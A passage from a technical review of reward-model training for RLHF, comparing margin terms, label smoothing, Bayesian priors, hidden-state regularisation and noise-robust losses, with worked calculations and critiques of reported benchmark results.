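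In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter reward models, with λ = 0.001 for the penalised one, and measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare responses with those of a reference model and adjusts for length.

| Policy | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| Plain reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
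| Penalised reward model | 9.02% | 1,337 |

The reported 7% gain is relative and amounts to 0.61 percentage points. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the sampling error of each win rate can be close to one percentage point, so the win rates provide little evidence of a difference. The drop of almost 40% in length is much too large to be due to chance.

These two reward models produced rewards on different scales. During training, the policy's average reward ranged from about −11 to −5 with Skywork's model and from about −1 to 1 with the penalised one. At equal β, the KL penalty may therefore have held the policy trained with the penalised model closer to its starting point. But that wouldn't explain its shorter responses, because the starting policy's responses were long. A weaker preference for elaborate style in the penalised model explains them better and fits the RM-Bench results.

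It is unclear why a penalty on the mean score should weaken a preference for style. One possible explanation is that the mean score r̄ equals w · h̄, where h̄ is the average hidden state, so the penalty discourages the scalar head from relying on whatever the training responses have in common. If many of them share a polished style, the head may rely on it less. Hong and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't compare their penalty with one on squared scores, which would show whether limiting the spread of scores adds anything.

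### A Beta prior on the preference probability

Two researchers from the same team later developed a method that does limit the margin. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces variational in-context reward modelling, in which the reward model reads N example comparisons before it scores a response, so users can change its preferences without retraining it. For each response, the model returns a utility u and a confidence s. The reward margin is the difference between the two utilities, u⁺ − u⁻, which gives a predicted preference μ = σ(u⁺ − u⁻). The two confidences determine a positive number τ.

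Together, μ and τ describe a Beta distribution over the unknown preference probability z. A distribution Beta(a, b) covers the values between 0 and 1, has mean a/(a + b), and gets narrower as a + b grows. Here a = μτ and b = (1 − μ)τ. The loss is

−E[log z] + λ · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(α₀, β₀)),

where Beta(α₀, β₀) is the prior. The loss on one pair simplifies to λ times the KL divergence between the model's distribution and Beta(α₀ + 1/λ, β₀), plus a constant. The minimum is therefore where these two distributions are equal:

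μ* = (α₀ + 1/λ) / (α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ).

In effect, the prior contributes α₀ wins and β₀ losses, and the observed label counts as 1/λ wins. The optimal margin is log((α₀ + 1/λ)/β₀), which is always finite. With the uniform prior that Hong, Tang and Wang chose (α₀ = β₀ = 1), λ = 1 gives a win probability of 2/3 and a margin of 0.69, and λ = 0.1 gives 11/12 and 2.4. The ordinary loss with target probabilities of 2/3 and 11/12 would have the same optimal margins, so the prior acts much like label smoothing.

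However, the method divides λ by the number of examples N, so the limit on the margin rises with N.

| λ | Best margin, N = 1 | Best margin, N = 4 | Best margin, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The reasoning is that more examples make the user's criterion clearer, but those examples come from other prompts and don't show how many people would disagree about a given pair. At λ = 0.1 and N = 16, the best prediction from a single label is 99.4%.

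Hong, Tang and Wang's theorem rules out infinite margins as an optimum on the training pairs. They say it guarantees that the reward model can't be overoptimized, but a policy can still exploit a wrong ranking when the margins are small, so the theorem doesn't rule out overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues.

Their experiments support the theorem only in part. Over 512 training steps, the average μ rose for all three values of λ and ended higher when λ was smaller, as expected. In an ablation, they reversed a share of the example comparisons and checked whether the model reversed its preferences equally often on new pairs. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.26 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.25 for the new loss without the KL term, 0.14 with a fixed λ and 0.10 with λ divided by N. So the improvement comes from the prior rather than the Beta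 distribution itself. They call this gap an expected calibration error, but it depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't measure reward scale.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, a trusted measure comparable to a gold reward. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 53.8% with the new reward model at λ = 0.1, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% for a program that checks the final answer. With a stronger prior (λ = 0.5), it reached only 50.2%. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The reward in these runs was the utility multiplied by a function of the confidence, so the theorem's limit on the margin doesn't apply to it directly. The Bradley-Terry model also had a different base model and was given no examples, so the gain is hard to attribute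 to the prior.

### Regularising the hidden states

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, put the restraint on the network beneath the scalar head. A new head starts with random weights, and training it can distort what the language model learned in pretraining. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) therefore keeps the original text-generation head next to the reward head and trains both on the same hidden states. The total loss is

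(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss,

where α sets the balance. The simplest text-generation loss, which raises the probability of the preferred response, gave the most stable results.

GRM limits neither the offset nor the spread of the scores. Scaling up the reward head leaves the text-generation loss unchanged and lowers the reward loss on separable data, so the best margin is still infinite. But the hidden states have to remain useful for generating text, which may slow their growth in the short training runs typical of reward models.

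The method improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs from the same source and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With only 40,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a linear reward head, it raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 68.2% to 78.3%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which used GRM as a baseline for a newer method, reported a similar rise on RewardBench, from 67.5% to 78.8%, with a Gemma 2 model.

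Yang and colleagues tested overoptimization with 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses per prompt, the Mistral version of GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, while the plain reward model reached 0.5. This gain came from better rankings, since reward scale does not affect which response is selected. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold score of the plain models began to fall early in training while their proxy score still rose. With GRM, both scores rose together. When Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, GRM still reached a gold score above 1.0 without a marked decline.

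## Margin terms and losses that use preference strength

A penalty on the scores does not depend on how strongly people prefer one response to the other. Some datasets record this strength by having annotators choose between grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". In others, annotators rate each response separately, and the difference between the ratings measures the strength of the preference. Lambert notes that most developers keep only the winner. Developers who use preference strength usually change the loss.

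### The margin term in Llama 2

The best-known change comes from *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of language models from Meta. Its developers trained reward models with the loss

−log σ(Δ − m),

where the margin term m depends on the annotator's grade. They tried two sets of values. In the larger set, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". On Meta's own helpfulness test set, the term improved accuracy on pairs with a clear preference, and the larger values improved it further.

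*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished as they collected more data.

### A margin term doesn't limit the margin

With m included, the loss is log(1 + e^(m − Δ)), and its slope, −σ(m − Δ), is negative at every finite reward margin Δ. The loss on a pair with m = 3 therefore keeps falling as its reward margin grows past 3. Single-label pairs and separable data still have no finite best margins, just as without m.

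The term actually makes the margins larger. The loss at a margin of Δ equals the plain loss at Δ − m, so reaching any given loss takes a margin larger by m. For example, the plain loss falls to 0.127 at a margin of 2, while the loss with m = 3 gets there only at a margin of 5. Under gradient flow from zero, a single margin now follows

Δ + e^(Δ − m) = t + e^(−m).

With m = 3, the margin is 7.5 at t = 100 and 12.2 at t = 10,000, compared with 4.6 and 9.2 under the plain loss.

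When annotators disagree, the best margin is finite but too large. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer response A, 25 prefer B, and all of them give the same grade. The average loss is

−0.75 log σ(Δ − m) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ − m).

When the true preference is 75%, the expected loss is lowest at a reward margin of 1.10 for m = 0, 1.78 for m = 1 and 3.69 for m = 3. Read as log-odds, these margins correspond to preferences of 75%, 86% and 98%. A single temperature can't correct the overestimates, because the required temperature is 3.4 for pairs with m = 3 and 1 for pairs with m = 0.

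### Scaling the loss instead

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the margin term with a simpler idea. Three to five annotators graded most pairs in their dataset from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). After removing pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much, Wang and colleagues had 6,766 pairs for training. Their scaled loss,

−m log σ(Δ),

multiplies the plain loss by the grade, which has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. (NormBT also multiplies the loss by a weight, but takes the weight from the hidden states.)

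The table compares the three losses for a pair with m = 3. The loss values come from Wang and colleagues, and the gradient sizes follow from the formulas.

| Reward margin Δ | Plain loss | Margin-term loss | Scaled loss | Plain gradient | Margin-term gradient | Scaled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
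| −1 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin term mainly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It makes the gradient more than ten times as large as under the plain loss at Δ = 3, but hardly changes the gradient at Δ = −3. The scaled loss triples the gradient everywhere, so the increase is largest for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, where the gradient is already larger.

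The scaled loss also inflates the scores less than the margin term does. Under gradient flow, multiplying the loss by 3 has the same effect as training three times as long, which eventually adds only log 3 ≈ 1.1 to the margin, while the margin term adds 3. When 75 of 100 annotators prefer one response, the best margin remains 1.1 if all 100 give the same grade. It rises to log 9 ≈ 2.2 if the 75 say "much better" and the other 25 say only "slightly better", because each majority vote then counts three times.

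Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with each loss, starting from either Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives each model's average score on RewardBench.

| Starting point | Plain | Margin term | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

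The scaled loss did best from both starting points. Wang and colleagues suggest that it uses preference strength most effectively, and that it is more robust to annotation errors because most errors occur on slight preferences, which get the smallest weight. They also suggest that the margin term's high loss on correctly ranked pairs could push the model away from correct predictions. This could only happen through the shared weights, if enlarging the margins on easy pairs disturbs the ranking of other pairs, because the gradient from a single pair always increases that pair's margin.

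The differences are modest. With 2,985 test pairs, the sampling error is about half a point, and Wang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its RewardBench score. Xie and colleagues' results for Gemma and Llama are similar, with the margin term scoring below the plain loss and the rating difference as a weight scoring slightly above it. But *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained three smaller models on each of two graded datasets, and the scaled loss beat the margin term in five of six comparisons on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench.

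### Where each loss is satisfied

Other losses stop rewarding larger margins once the margin reaches a target m. The hinge loss max(0, m − Δ) falls linearly as the margin Δ grows and is zero for Δ ≥ m. The squared loss (Δ − m)² is smallest at Δ = m and rises if Δ grows further. The IPO objective, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, uses a squared loss of this kind. The table shows the best margin under each loss for m = 1, with the same m for every annotator.

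| Loss | All annotators agree | 95% agree | 75% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, −log σ(Δ) | infinite | 2.94 | 1.10 |
| Margin term, −log σ(Δ − 1) | infinite | 3.90 | 1.78 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − Δ) | any value from 1 up | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, (Δ − 1)² | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The hinge loss keeps the scale finite by discarding information about how many annotators agree. Its best margin is m for any majority short of unanimity, whether 51% or 99%. The squared loss keeps this information, because its best margin is m(2p − 1), where p is the share of annotators who agree. Neither margin is a log-odds, so developers have to fit a separate curve to get a preference probability from the scores.

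Squared losses can also apply to single responses. The helpfulness model that Wang and colleagues used as a starting point was trained to predict each response's rating, from 0 to 4, by minimising the squared error. This determines the offset and spread of the scores, and it doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. The model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for a model trained from the same base with the scaled loss.

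Further Bradley-Terry training can undo this fixed scale. Wang and colleagues trained the helpfulness model with the scaled loss for one epoch, or about 53 steps, then extrapolated the weights further in the direction they had moved. This produced their best reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, but the rewards it gave the benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A response with a reward of −15 was about equally likely to be preferred or rejected. The extrapolation probably contributed to this range, so the loss alone may not account for it.

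### Hinge, norm-divided and margin-boosting losses in practice

Hong and colleagues tested their theory about hidden states with three losses: the hinge loss; a norm-divided loss, which replaces Δ with Δ / √((r⁺)² + (r⁻)²); and a margin-boosting loss, which adds −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻) to the plain loss. The table shows Kendall's τ with the gold model's ranking, for new prompts and responses from unfamiliar language models.

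| Base model | Plain | Hinge | Norm-divided | Margin-boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.449 | 0.494 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3B | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.585 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.556 |

For three of the four models, training with the hinge loss instead of the plain loss lowered accuracy on familiar prompts and response types by at most 0.3 percentage points. A reward model can evidently learn to rank responses well without a loss that always favours larger margins.

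The norm-divided loss did worst throughout. Dividing the margin by the norm of the two scores gives the same quotient for scores of 0.1 and −0.1 as for 100 and −100, so the loss doesn't fix their scale. The quotient also depends on the scores' arbitrary offset. For example, scores of 1 and −1 give 1.41, while scores of 4 and 2, which have the same margin, give 0.45.

The margin-boosting loss also depends on the offset, because it pushes the score of every preferred response above zero and the score of every rejected response below it. A good response that lost to an even better one must therefore get a negative score. This requirement could explain the poor results of both losses as well as Hong and colleagues' theory about hidden-state lengths does.

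The margin-boosting loss adds two terms, which together are the loss used to train Sun and colleagues' classifier. That classifier did worse than the Bradley-Terry model when few labels were wrong. The gold model's labels contain no random errors, so the poor results here fit that pattern.

### Learning thresholds from graded preferences

The margin-term loss doesn't correspond to a complete model of the annotator's choice. If σ(Δ − m) is the probability that an annotator prefers A and σ(−Δ − m) is the probability that they prefer B, the two don't add up to 1. At Δ = 0 and m = 3, their sum is 0.09. *Beyond Binary Preferences* criticises margin terms and scaled losses for lacking such a model and for requiring developers to choose the values of m by hand. It proposes ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

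In this model, an annotator perceives the margin Δ plus logistic noise and reports a grade according to where the result falls among a set of learned thresholds. With three grades in each direction and a tie, there are six thresholds. For a grade between thresholds a and b, the probability is

σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its probability is σ(Δ − a). Its loss is therefore the Llama 2 loss with a learned threshold in place of m.

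A pair's grade determines whether it has a finite best margin. Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the negative thresholds are −0.5, −1.5 and −3.

| Grade | Interval | Best margin | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 24% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 24% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 2.25 | 36% |
| Much better | above 3 | infinite | approaches 100% |

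For the middle grades, the best margin is the midpoint of the interval, and a larger margin makes the prediction worse. For the top grade, the prediction keeps improving as the margin grows, without limit.

With learned thresholds, even the middle grades can drift. Doubling all the thresholds and margins widens the intervals and raises the highest probability for "slightly better" from 24% to 46%. The penalty on the squared thresholds stops this expansion, but it doesn't guarantee a finite optimum in general, although *Beyond Binary Preferences* says it does. The penalty doesn't include the scores, so the total loss keeps falling if the network can raise the margins of "much better" pairs without changing the others.

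The paper also tests an all-threshold loss, which adds up one logistic loss for each threshold. (As printed, its formula puts "slightly better" in the same interval as a tie, probably because of an indexing error.) The all-threshold loss generally did worse than ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds. The latter had the highest average of the six methods in seven of the 12 combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark. The other methods included the margin term, the scaled loss and soft labels. Every run used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much of this pattern would recur with other seeds.

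*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that ordinal regression makes errors less severe. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs by an average margin of 3.8, while the ordinal model misranked 282 pairs by an average of 0.5. The lower error count is a real improvement in ranking, but the smaller errors could simply reflect a smaller reward scale, since dividing the plain model's scores by 7.6 would also reduce its average error to 0.5. A fair comparison of severity would first divide each model's margins by its fitted temperature.

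A similar problem affects the paper's comparison between fitting thresholds during training and fitting them afterwards. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model, which learned its thresholds during training, predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to the finished margins of three other models, accuracy was 16.1% with the margin term, 10.9% with the scaled loss and 12.9% with soft labels. Random guessing among the seven grades would be right about 14% of the time, so the scaled-loss and soft-label models did worse than chance even though they rank pairs well. The fitting procedure moved the thresholds without rescaling the margins to match the noise, which may explain the low accuracy.

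### Margins that adapt during training

Some methods compute m from the model itself, so that they don't need graded labels. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, do this for reward models that judge how well a language model plays a fictional character. Their reward model keeps its text-generation head, and the adaptive margin is

m = log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x),

where π is the probability that this head gives a response. If the model already finds the preferred response more likely, m is positive and the loss demands a larger reward margin. If it finds the rejected response more likely, m is negative and the pair has less influence, which should reduce the damage from wrong labels.

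Substituting this m gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applied to r(x, y) − log π(y|x). The reward margin that minimizes the loss is therefore the usual log-odds plus m, so the scores mix people's preferences with the model's own log-probabilities. As printed, these log-probabilities are summed over all tokens, so they depend on length and can make m very large. A pair with m = 20 receives almost the full gradient until its margin approaches 20.

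Fang and colleagues measured agreement with human labels on two qualities, consistency with the character's background and attractiveness of the portrayal.

| Training method | Consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Adaptive margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Adaptive margin and text-generation loss | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Both, plus additional data labelled by the model | 69.4% | 68.2% |

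These gains are much larger than those from fixed margin terms. However, the plain model was right only 50.8% and 52.0% of the time for new characters, which is close to guessing. Fang and colleagues had trained it for two epochs on fewer than 5,000 pairs, so part of the gain may come from avoiding overfitting.

### The case for larger margins

Some researchers try to limit reward margins, but others argue that the margins are too small. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) found that the margins of ordinary reward models clustered around zero on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. When they had GPT-4 grade the strength of preference in part of the dataset, its grades were much more spread out. They also found that more accurate models had larger average margins, and concluded that reward models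 need larger margins to tell good responses from bad ones.

But a well-calibrated model of limited accuracy should have small margins. Their 410-million-parameter Pythia model ranked 58.9% of test pairs correctly, and their 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 71.7% correctly. If all of a model's margins are the same size, the best sizes for these accuracies are 0.36 and 0.93. Better models can justify larger margins, but enlarging a model's margins doesn't necessarily make it better.

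Qin and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Using GPT-4's grades as margin terms raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs it had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set. They then developed a method that needs no grades. If a pair's margin Δ is below the batch mean μ, the loss becomes −log σ(Δ − μ), and otherwise it stays the same. This raised accuracy for all five base models on all six preference datasets. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the small Pythia model, while the Llama model gained between 0.15 and 0.72 points. As with Llama 3, the benefit seems to shrink when the reward model is already good.

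With the batch method, margin growth no longer slows as margins get larger. For a pair below the mean, μ − Δ is positive, so if the optimiser treats μ as fixed, the gradient is larger than one half however large the margins are. Consider two pairs with separately adjustable margins that start near zero. The pair with the smaller margin keeps catching up and raising the mean, so both margins grow by about a quarter per unit of training time. At t = 100 they are above 25, compared with 4.6 under the plain loss. Qin and colleagues evaluated their models by accuracy and best-of-n sampling, neither of which would reveal this growth.

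Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, argue for larger margins in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. Their argument starts from Razin and colleagues' result that a low reward variance slows down policy training. If a policy gives either of two responses with equal probability, the variance of the reward is Δ²/4, so a larger margin means a larger variance. To enlarge the margins, they add the term

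λ · σ((δ̃ − δ)/α)

to the loss, where δ is a pair's margin and δ̃ the median margin. Although this term also keeps falling as δ grows, it never exceeds λ, and its pull weakens for pairs far from the median.

With randomly composed batches, the term raised the length-adjusted win rate against the original model by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points for four language models. When each batch contained a wide range of margins, the term still helped all four models, but two of them gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The sampling error of the raw win rates is about 1.75 points, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than any single gain. Ru and colleagues' complete method did better still, but it also filters out doubtful pairs and changes how batches are composed, neither of which directly rewards larger margins. When they raised λ from 2 to 3, margins and accuracy kept rising but the win rate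 fell.

For separate reward models, the variance argument supports better spacing between likely responses rather than a larger overall scale, because Razin and colleagues normalised the scores in their experiments. The two positions are compatible if larger margins help by changing the spacing or order of the scores and do harm by inflating their scale. A controlled experiment could separate these effects by training reward models with and without a margin term, fitting a temperature to each on the same held-out pairs, and dividing each model's scores by its temperature. If the margin-term model still had a lower log loss, and policies trained on it at equal β still earned more gold reward, its margins would contain real information about preferences, whereas an advantage that disappeared after rescaling would have come from scale alone.

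## Label smoothing and other soft targets

A margin term leaves the target preference probability at 1, which no finite margin reaches. Label smoothing lowers the target to 1 − ε, so the loss on a pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

Its slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε), which is zero at

Δ* = log((1 − ε)/ε).

Because −log σ(−Δ) equals Δ − log σ(Δ), the smoothed loss equals the plain loss plus εΔ. The added term has a constant gradient of ε, which pushes the margin down, so the margin stops growing when the plain loss's gradient magnitude, σ(−Δ), has fallen to ε.

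| ε | Best margin, one label | Predicted preference | Best margin, 75% agreement | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 100% | 1.10 | 75.0% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99% | 1.07 | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 95% | 0.97 | 72.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.85 | 70.0% |

Label smoothing with ε = 0.01 makes little difference in a short run. One label smoothed this way behaves like the earlier example of 100 labels with one dissenter, where training ends before the dissenting label limits the margin.

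The limit holds regardless of how many parameters the network has. Each smoothed label counts as 1 − ε wins for the preferred response and ε wins for the other, much like Yan's fictitious wins, so the loss grows without bound if any training margin does.

### What smoothing leaves open

Label smoothing gives every pair the same target, however clear the preference. If many annotators judge a pair and a share p prefers one response, smoothing moves the average target from p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With ε = 0.1, the margin for a 75% preference falls from 1.10 to 0.85, and the margin for a 99% preference falls from 4.6 to 2.1. Smoothing shrinks the larger margin proportionally more, so no single temperature can restore both.

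Gaps also add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, and so on through ten comparisons, and each response's score can vary independently. With ε = 0.1, each comparison adds 2.2, so the first and last responses differ by 22, or odds of about 3.5 billion to one. Directly comparing distant responses reduces the gap. In a chain of four responses, the gap between best and worst is 6.6, but it falls to 3.9 if annotators compare all six pairs and always agree with the ranking.

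Smoothing doesn't correct the order of rarely compared responses either. If option 3 in Zhu and colleagues' example wins its only comparison, smoothing with ε = 0.1 still leaves its reward 2.2 above the best option's.

Nothing limits the margins on pairs outside the training data. In a linear reward model, if a training pair has a margin of 2.2, a new pair whose feature difference points the same way but is ten times as long has a margin of 22. A penalty on the weights would at least discourage weight in directions that aren't needed to fit the training pairs.

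### Correcting for flipped labels

Label smoothing makes predictions more cautious but doesn't try to recover the preferences behind faulty labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that does. They assume that each recorded label is the true preference, flipped with a known probability ε below one half. Writing ℓ(Δ) for the plain loss −log σ(Δ), their loss is

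[(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) − ε ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

The unbiased loss subtracts the loss on the opposite label, whereas smoothing adds it. Averaged over the random flips, the unbiased loss equals the plain loss on the true label. For example, if 75% of people prefer response A and 10% of labels are then flipped, 70% of the labels favour A. The best margin is then 0.85 under the plain loss, 0.66 under smoothing with ε = 0.1, and 1.10 under the unbiased loss, which is the correct margin for a 75% preference.

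On a pair with one label, however, the unbiased loss equals ℓ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε), which falls without limit as Δ grows. The magnitude of its gradient never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 for ε = 0.1. Under gradient flow from zero, the margin reaches 14.5 at t = 100 and about 1,250 at t = 10,000, compared with 4.6 and 9.2 under the plain loss. The correction works only if similar pairs with opposite labels share parameters, so that their errors cancel. If a network can fit every pair separately, its margins will grow faster with the correction than without it.

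Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the network's parameters and outputs are bounded. Under this and other assumptions, they show that flips multiply the error by about 1/(1 − 2ε), so reaching a given accuracy takes about 1.6 times as much data at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as much at ε = 0.4. Before division by 1 − 2ε, flips add a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the loss on a pair, where Δ is the margin, so bounding the outputs also limits the variance.

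Most of their experiments train a policy directly on preference pairs, but one uses separate reward models. In that experiment, a language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels, trained each reward model for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, and then optimised a policy with PPO.

| Reward model loss | Mean true reward |
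|---|---|
| Plain, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Plain, 40% flipped | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.87 |
| Unbiased, 40% flipped | 0.94 |

The reward models may have had very different scales. The clean labels always matched the classifier's ranking, so about 60% of the noisy labels for any kind of pair were correct. With ε = 0.4, the best margins are therefore 0.08 with smoothing, 0.41 with the plain loss and infinite with the unbiased loss. Scale alone doesn't explain the results, because smoothing gives the smallest margins but came second. Because training was short, the experiment also gives little evidence of how the unbiased loss behaves once a network has memorised its labels.

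### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when both responses are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip probability ε. With p = σ(Δ), their loss is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

For ε below one half, this loss keeps falling towards its lower bound of −log(1 − ε) as Δ grows, so a single label still has no finite best margin. The table compares how strongly each loss increases the margin when ε = 0.1.

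| Current margin Δ | Plain | Smoothing | Unbiased | Pair-specific flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The losses differ mainly at Δ = −3, where the model scores the response labelled as rejected well above the chosen one. The other losses produce a large gradient towards fitting the label, while this one discounts the label as probably wrong. If the estimated flip probability is above one half, the gradient reverses and training favours the response labelled as rejected.

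A logistic regression estimates the flip probability from the responses' lengths, likelihoods under the model and current scores. Training alternates between this regression and the main model. Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the same preferences as clean data would if the flip probabilities are right. But it may not be possible to work out those probabilities from the labels alone. If 75% of labels favour one response, the true preference could be 75% with no flips or 100% with a quarter of the labels flipped. The best margin is 1.10 in the first case and infinite in the second, so the assumed flip rate partly determines the reward scale.

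They tested policies trained directly on preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of clean UltraFeedback test pairs ranked correctly by the rewards implied by a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.22 | 58.63 | 51.87 |
| Label smoothing | 67.20 | 59.00 | 53.93 |
| Unbiased | 70.13 | 61.70 | 47.67 |
| Pair-specific flips | 73.05 | 69.77 | 70.77 |

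The large advantage at 40% comes from a favourable setting. A logistic model of pair features chose which labels to flip, and the method fitted the same type of model, though with only the length features. Real labelling mistakes may be harder to predict. Without added flips, the method improved accuracy but not the generated text, which had a win rate of 66.85%, compared with 67.00% for the plain loss.

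### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues don't assume a flip rate and instead let the reward model revise the labels as it learns. Every label y starts at 1 for the recorded choice. In each epoch, their algorithm

1. trains the model on the current labels with learning rate η, and
2. replaces each label y by (1 − b)y + b · σ(Δ), where b sets how fast the labels move towards the model's predictions.

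Suppose b = 0.7 and the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 60% after the first epoch. The label becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the margin that minimizes the loss for that pair falls from infinity to 0.94.

When each response has its own score, frequently compared pairs receive large updates, and their margins approach the observed frequencies before the labels have moved far. A rare pair has a much smaller gradient, but its label moves just as fast and soon matches the model's prediction. The pair then stops contributing to the gradient, so the scores stay near their starting values.

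For a linear reward model trained with very small steps on the full dataset, the result can be calculated exactly. With n pairs, the weights change at the rate (η/n) Σ (yᵢ − σ(Δᵢ))zᵢ, and each label changes at the rate −b(yᵢ − σ(Δᵢ)). The total movement of the weights is therefore proportional to the total movement of the labels. Using this to eliminate the labels shows that the weights follow gradient flow on the ordinary loss, with the original labels, plus the penalty

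(b/2η) ‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ are the starting weights. In this setting, iterative data smoothing is a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point. In the three-option example, b = 0.002η corresponds to a prior variance of 0.5, at which option 1 stays ahead even if it loses its only comparison with option 3.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the process can settle only when all options have equal scores, so it works only if training stops in time. But their equations use a single label variable for won and lost comparisons, which moves the labels of lost comparisons towards the probability of the opposite result. In their published algorithm, each label moves towards the prediction for its own comparison, and training can settle at unequal scores.

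They first tested iterative data smoothing on 60 simulated comparisons among 10 or 20 options, with η = 0.01 and b = 0.001. Test loss eventually rose with maximum likelihood, but with smoothing it kept falling until it converged. As they loosened the KL penalty, the policy trained on the smoothed scores approached the best possible reward, while the one trained on maximum likelihood scores got worse. They ran only one random seed, and the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons the sample contains.

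For their neural reward models, they used η = 10⁻⁵ and b = 0.7. The test loss again kept falling, whereas under ordinary training it soon rose. They then took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method and trained a 125-million-parameter policy on it. With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, but with the smoothed one it kept rising. Both reward models came from their best checkpoints, so avoiding later epochs doesn't fully explain the gain. On a summarisation dataset, the policies' gold rewards differed clearly even though the reward models' losses and accuracies were similar.

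### Can the model confirm its own errors?

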